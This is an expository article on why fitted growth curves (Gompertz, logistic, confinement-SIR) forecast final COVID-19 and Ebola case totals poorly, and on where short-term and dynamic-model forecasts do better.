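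An M fitted to early counts is at best an estimate of the size of the current wave. Català and colleagues limit their long-term estimates to the current wave and suggest treating a second wave as an independent epidemic with its own numbers. *Predicting the Trajectory of Any COVID19 Epidemic From the Best Straight Line* distinguishes the plateau of a fitted curve from the "burnout saturation value", the level reached if the infection runs its course, and lists the burnout value as an open question.

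### A lockdown that may or may not be enough

Even the size of the current wave may be impossible to predict from an early fit. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* that nobody can forecast precisely when an epidemic will peak, or when it will end after the peak. Their preprint, *Predictability* (2020), reaches the same conclusion.

They add confinement to the SIR model. Each day a proportion q of the susceptible people who are still moving about goes into confinement, and a proportion p of those confined comes out again, to do essential work or because they ignore the rules. With H for the number of people in confinement and γ for the rate at which infected people recover or die, the equations are

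dS/dt = −βSI/N − qS + pH

dH/dt = qS − pH

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

As long as only a small part of the population has been infected, the share of people outside confinement falls from 1 towards p/(p + q). The growth rate of I, the number of active cases, t days after the lockdown begins is then

[βp/(p + q) − γ] + βq/(p + q) · exp(−(p + q)t)

The second term decays to zero, leaving the bracket as the growth rate. If the bracket is negative, active cases eventually peak and decline. If it is positive, the lockdown slows the epidemic without stopping it, and growth becomes exponential again at a lower rate. The curve of active cases bends in both cases, so a bend is not evidence that the lockdown will stop the epidemic.

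Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020, taking the closure of schools on 11 March as the start of confinement. They used a Bayesian method, which produces many sets of parameter values, with sets that are more plausible given the data appearing more often. The epidemic peaked in 26% of these sets and only slowed in the other 74%. The 95% range for the forecast ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially.

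Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April, but this doesn't refute the 26% because the forecast assumed only the measures already in place. On 30 March, the day after the data ended, the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. The end of the epidemic was still uncertain after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the plausible dates for active cases to fall below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October.

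### Error-free data

Castro and colleagues also tested whether better data would help. They generated a series from their own model, with no noise or missing cases, and fitted the model to the growing phase. They used β = 0.425, p = 0.007, q = 0.062 and γ = 0.021 per day, for which the growth rate falls from 0.404 per day to 0.022 and stays there, so the lockdown fails. The fit still gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would work. It also produced a wide range of possible futures, which more data did not always narrow.

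This seems to contradict the rule that perfect data and the right equation determine the parameters exactly. The Bayesian method probably explains the difference, because it also estimates the size of the noise and starts from an assumption that keeps the estimate above zero. For thirty perfect counts, that assumption amounts to noise of about 2.6%, so curves that miss the data by a couple of per cent still count as plausible. The test shows that nearly perfect data are not enough to determine the parameters, which matters to a forecaster because no health ministry's counts are accurate to 2.6%.

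In Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*, the modeller Bhatt says this unpredictability is not a new finding, but he sees value in drawing attention to it.

### What carries over to descriptive curves

If the bracket in the growth rate formula is exactly zero, only the second term remains. That term falls by the same proportion every day, so active cases follow a Gompertz curve with c = p + q. The Gompertz curve therefore describes a lockdown on the border between success and failure.

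The table compares three outbreaks that start with 100 active cases and a growth rate of 0.404 per day. The first uses the parameters of the error-free test. The other two use lockdown speeds chosen so that all three outbreaks have almost the same count on day 18.

| Growth rate in the long run | Day 9 | Day 18 | Day 40 | Day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (lockdown fails) | 1,579 | 7,627 | 43,200 | 359,000 |
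| 0 (Gompertz) | 1,596 | 7,626 | 35,100 | 57,900 |
| −0.010 (lockdown works) | 1,602 | 7,626 | 32,200 | 25,800 |

For the first 18 days the three counts stay within 2% of each other. A forecaster who fits a Gompertz curve will get something like the middle row whichever outbreak is real, and an error range around its limit will exclude the top row. The same is true of the logistic, the GL curve and the GLM, because g falls to zero on all of them. Castro and colleagues themselves object that such curves cannot represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping, or a plateau lasting for months like Spain's.

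They also acknowledge that descriptive curves fit single outbreaks well if control measures hold until the disease dies out. Their argument is therefore strongest against using M as a forecast and much weaker against forecasting the next few days. On day 23, five days after the counts coincide, the top and bottom rows are still within 4% of each other.

### The three-times rule

Tátrai and Várallyay's rule is to trust a fitted limit only when it is below three times the current count. They derived it from Chinese regions where the first wave was over, refitting their curve from day 10 onwards and comparing each limit with the final count. After a period of huge overestimates, limits between two and three times the current count were too high by at most a factor of two. Limits at exactly twice the current count were too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, and the errors below that were moderate.

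The Chinese regions are a favourable test. All of them had strict control measures, and the study gives no result for places whose counts clearly departed from the S-shape, such as South Korea. A forecaster can't use a rule based on outbreaks that levelled off smoothly to predict whether the next one will.

Tátrai and Várallyay also published limits for other countries, using data up to 27 March 2020. Català and colleagues list the counts that four of those countries had reached by 29 April.

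| Country | M on 27 March | M ÷ current count | Reported by 29 April | Reported ÷ M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 111,347 | 2.19 | 157,641 | 1.42 |
| Ireland | 5,785 | 2.73 | 19,877 | 3.44 |
| France | 116,741 | 3.54 | 126,835 | 1.09 |
| Belgium | 172,684 | 23.71 | 49,227 | 0.29 |

Germany and Ireland met the rule, so their fitted limits should have been somewhat too high. Within five weeks, both countries' case counts had passed those limits, and Ireland's count was more than three times its limit. France narrowly failed the rule, but its limit was closer to its later count than Germany's or Ireland's was. Cuba's limit of 963 was 12 times its count at the time of the fit and should have been far too high, but its first wave reached more than 2,400 cases.

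The Gompertz fits discussed earlier do no better. The fitted limit for Costa Rica on 1 April was 2.4 times the case count, and the fitted limit for the 2026 Ebola outbreak was 1.7 times the count in mid-July. Both outbreaks passed their limits, and the Ebola outbreak did so in just over two weeks.

The rule offers some protection against noise. When M is three times the count on a Gompertz curve, an error of 1% in c changes M by only about 1.1%. But this holds only if the outbreak keeps following the curve. If new cases arrive at a constant rate, a matched Gompertz limit is always 2.7 times the count, so it would pass the test every day despite being wrong.

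### Waiting for the peak

A more cautious forecaster might wait until daily cases have peaked. In *An Efficient COVID-19 Prediction Model* (2020), Sanchez-Caballero, Selles and colleagues state that a logistic fit can predict the total only after the inflection point. They placed the peak in daily cases at 23 March in Italy and 29 March in Spain, and made their forecasts about a week later.

| Country | Date of fit | M | 95% range | R-squared | Reported by 29 April |
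|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 April | 136,500 | 134,000–138,900 | 0.9996 | 201,505 |
| Spain | 4 April | 153,700 | 149,400–157,900 | 0.9996 | 213,942 |

By the end of April, Italy's count was 45% above the top of its predicted range, and Spain's was 35% above. Public data already showed this when the paper appeared on 20 May, but the paper still concludes that the model is reliable.

Waiting for the peak reduces the effect of noise, but the forecaster still has to know the shape of the decline. If daily cases are certain to have peaked today, the eventual total is 2 times today's cumulative count on a logistic curve, 2.7 times on a Gompertz curve and 3 times on a GLM with p = 0.5. On the unrestricted Richards curve fitted to the 2026 Ebola counts, it is about 5 times. Gompertz curves with the same cumulative counts at the peak as the two logistic fits would have had limits of about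 185,500 for Italy and 208,900 for Spain. These limits are much better than the logistic ones, but both countries had also passed them by 29 April.

It can also be hard to tell when a country is passing through the peak, as Català and colleagues note. The fitted curve doesn't reliably show this, because it can put the peak in the past while daily cases are still rising, as the Gompertz fit to the Ebola counts did.

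### Forecasts for the next few days

An early fit is much more useful for the coming week. From 17 March 2020, Català and colleagues published daily Gompertz forecasts for European countries. They fitted only the last 15 counts, because older ones reflected control measures that had since changed. When they checked the method against past data, the average error in the cumulative count was about 2% for the next day and 5% for the fifth day.

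Forecasts were more accurate, especially near the peak, when the last three days had a hundred times the weight of the other twelve. Concentrating the weight on only the last one or two days made forecasts worse, presumably because so few counts are too noisy.

The error ranges were too narrow even over this short period. Català and colleagues calculated them at a significance level of 0.01, so they should have contained the actual count 99% of the time. They contained it about 90% of the time on the first day and about 60% on the fifth.

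As with the Cuban and Ebola forecasts, the errors look larger as a share of the new cases. The forecasts Català and colleagues made on 29 April for 4 May illustrate the size of the difference.

| Country | Count on 29 April | Forecast for 4 May | Reported on 4 May | Error as % of count | Error as % of new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 213,942 | 219,240 | 219,205 | 0.02% | 1% |
| Italy | 201,505 | 209,946 | 210,717 | −0.4% | −8% |
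| Germany | 157,641 | 162,370 | 163,175 | −0.5% | −15% |
| Netherlands | 38,416 | 39,918 | 40,571 | −1.6% | −30% |
| United Kingdom | 161,145 | 180,122 | 186,599 | −3.5% | −25% |

A hospital has to find beds for the new cases, so the last column matters more to it. A planner can allow for errors of up to 30%, although they are large, but can hardly allow for a limit that might be wrong by a factor of ten.

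The same fits gave values for M, such as 239,508 for Spain and 318,644 for the United Kingdom. Català and colleagues describe their long-term estimates as "objects for discussion rather than as results of the model".

### Slowing growth and unstable limits

A fit can also show that growth is slowing. In Costa Rica, the doubling time rose from about five and a half days in late March to eleven and a half in the four days to 1 April. A forecaster could have reported this slowdown on 1 April with some confidence. Predicting that the outbreak would end at 887 cases required the additional assumption that growth would keep slowing. Castro and colleagues therefore conclude that a slowdown does not justify putting off stronger measures.

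The fitted limit M is useful as a warning if the forecaster refits the curve for each of the last ten days, repeats this with two or three other equations, and publishes the lowest and highest values. Readers who see a wide gap between them will understand that the total is unknown. The highest limit would have been nearly three times the lowest in Costa Rica on 1 April, and about ten times the lowest for the 2026 Ebola counts.

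A narrow spread in the fitted limits is much weaker evidence than a wide one, because refits share most of their data and some of the curves are nearly identical. Costa Rica's fitted limits had almost settled by 5 April, but its case count passed them a month later.

### The dynamic Gompertz model

If c keeps changing, a forecaster can build that into the model. Harvey and Kattuman, in *Time Series Models Based on Growth Curves with Applications to Forecasting Coronavirus*, start from the logarithm of the growth rate. On a Gompertz curve g = bc exp(−ct), so

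ln g = ln(bc) − ct

which is a straight line with slope −c. M does not appear in it. The forecaster calculates g for each day by dividing the new cases by the previous day's cumulative count, and then follows the line through the logarithms.

In the dynamic version the slope can change from day to day. Ashby, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting epidemic trajectories*, the guide to a software package for these models, give the equations. Writing δ for the height of the line, and c for its downward slope, they are

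ln g_t = δ_t + noise

δ_t = δ_(t−1) − c_(t−1)

c_t = c_(t−1) + a small random change

The software estimates δ and c with a Kalman filter, which forecasts the next value, compares it with the reported one and corrects both estimates in proportion to the error. The user can also add a weekly pattern to account for weekend reporting. The ratio of the variance of the random changes in c to the variance of the noise determines how fast the estimate of c adapts. A high ratio makes the estimate follow every fluctuation, while a low one makes it respond slowly to a real change. Ashby and colleagues usually set the ratio to 0.005, based on experience.

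The software forecasts by holding c at its latest value and extending the line. As long as c is positive, the total has a limit M, roughly C exp(g/c). While g is still above c, daily cases will peak in ln(g/c)/c days. With g = 0.10 and c = 0.04, the peak is 23 days away. If data from the next few days lower the estimate of c to 0.03, the peak moves to 40 days away and M more than doubles.

Judging by the model's own estimates, such a limit seems to be of little use. In the guide's example from Gauteng province in South Africa, the random change in c has a standard deviation of about 0.014 per day. Over a week, the changes add up to a typical drift of 0.038, which is almost as large as c itself when c is 0.04. Ashby and colleagues therefore recommend the model for short forecasts. They also warn that its forecast bands are not calibrated, so a 68% band need not contain 68% of outcomes.

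For Gauteng, a forecast made on 19 April 2021 missed daily new cases by 13.9% on average over the first week and by 27% over two weeks. Most of the increase came from 27 April, a public holiday when few cases were reported. The published averages imply that the forecast for that day was about three times the reported number. Over the following six days, the average error was 12.8%.

### Restarting at a new wave

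When a new wave begins, g rises, and the estimate of c in the dynamic model can become negative, which means accelerating growth with no limit. Ashby and colleagues then restart the series by setting the cumulative count back to zero near the start of the new wave. They also set c to zero, so that the wave begins with exponential growth, but keep the model's estimates of noise and weekday patterns. After a restart, M refers only to the new wave, so a forecaster who wants the overall total has to add the earlier cases.

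They restart when the estimate of c is more than two standard errors below zero, and they date the restart to the day c first turned negative. In Gauteng's third wave, the signal came on 1 May 2021 and the restart was dated to 21 April. An earlier edition of *Forecasting epidemic trajectories* compares forecasts made on 25 June with and without a restart.

| Forecast period | Average error without restart | Average error with restart |
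|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15.2% | 9.5% |
| 14 days | 41.9% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but it comes from a single wave, and the example restarts the series on 29 April instead of 21 April, the date the rule gives. The signal would also have come later than 1 May in real time, because that date comes from an estimate that uses data up to 25 June. With data only up to 3 May, c is 1.8 standard errors below zero in the guide's output, still short of the threshold.

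### Adding information from outside the case counts

Case counts determine M poorly because they determine c poorly. If a forecaster knows something about c from another source, the range for M can narrow considerably.

Suppose g is 0.10 per day and the counts give a c of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.015. The 95% range for c runs from about 0.011 to 0.069, so M could be anywhere from 4 to more than 10,000 times the current count. Now suppose that earlier outbreaks of the same disease suggest a c of 0.06, with a standard error of 0.01. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared standard error gives

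c = (0.04/0.015² + 0.06/0.01²) / (1/0.015² + 1/0.01²) ≈ 0.054

with a standard error of 0.0083. The range for c is now 0.038 to 0.070, and M is between 4 and 14 times the count. The outside information has hardly changed the lower end, but it has removed the absurdly high values.

The result is only as reliable as the 0.06 and its standard error. Català and colleagues found values of c of about 0.2 per day in Chinese regions and took this as an upper limit for other countries, because China's measures were so strict. Values fitted to COVID-19 counts elsewhere in spring 2020 were far lower, at 0.059 in Cuba, 0.071 in the European Union and 0.078 in Costa Rica. With g at 0.10, M is 1.6 times the count if c is 0.2 and 5.4 times if c is 0.059. A forecaster who uses another country's c has to argue that the two countries have similar measures, compliance and testing.

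An upper limit on c is easier to defend, but it gives only a lower limit on M. If c is at most 0.2, Costa Rica's data for 28 March imply a final total of at least 560 cases, and the Ebola data for mid-July 2026 imply at least 2,400. Both turned out to be true, but neither would have helped a planner much.

Sanchez-Caballero and colleagues used a different kind of outside information, the lockdown date. For countries that had not yet peaked, they assumed that daily cases would peak 13 to 19 days after a lockdown, and doubled the cumulative count expected on that day to estimate M. In Spain, where their curve rose by about 8,300 cases a day near the peak, moving the peak from day 13 to day 19 adds about 100,000 cases to M. The doubling also assumes a symmetric curve, an assumption that failed in Italy and Spain.

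Information about M could come from an antibody survey or the size of earlier outbreaks. Because M counts reported cases, the forecaster has to multiply any estimate of infections by the share the authorities detect. If 100,000 people are likely to catch the disease and the authorities detect between 20% and 40% of infections, M is between 20,000 and 40,000 before the forecaster accounts for any other uncertainty. The population size gives a firm upper bound if each person counts only once, but it is usually far too high to be useful.

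Castro and colleagues suggest that mobile phone data could show how well people keep to a lockdown, which corresponds to p in their model. But they warn that a measured value may not be the right one to use in a simple model, because fitted parameters also reflect the effects of everything the model leaves out. In their error-free example, β/γ is about 20, so each case would infect about 20 people, whereas Tátrai and Várallyay cite an early estimate of 2.2 for COVID-19. The same warning applies to c, which combines the effects of policy, behaviour and testing.

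A forecaster also needs outside information about future conditions. *Bayesian Analysis for Inference of an Emerging Epidemic* studies an epidemic of citrus canker, a disease of citrus trees, in Florida. Major weather events were probably the main causes of the epidemic's slowdown, and nobody could have known about them at the beginning. The study therefore compares early predictions made without any knowledge of future conditions with predictions that assume some. A forecaster in March 2020 would have needed to know which restrictions governments would impose in April and when they would lift them.
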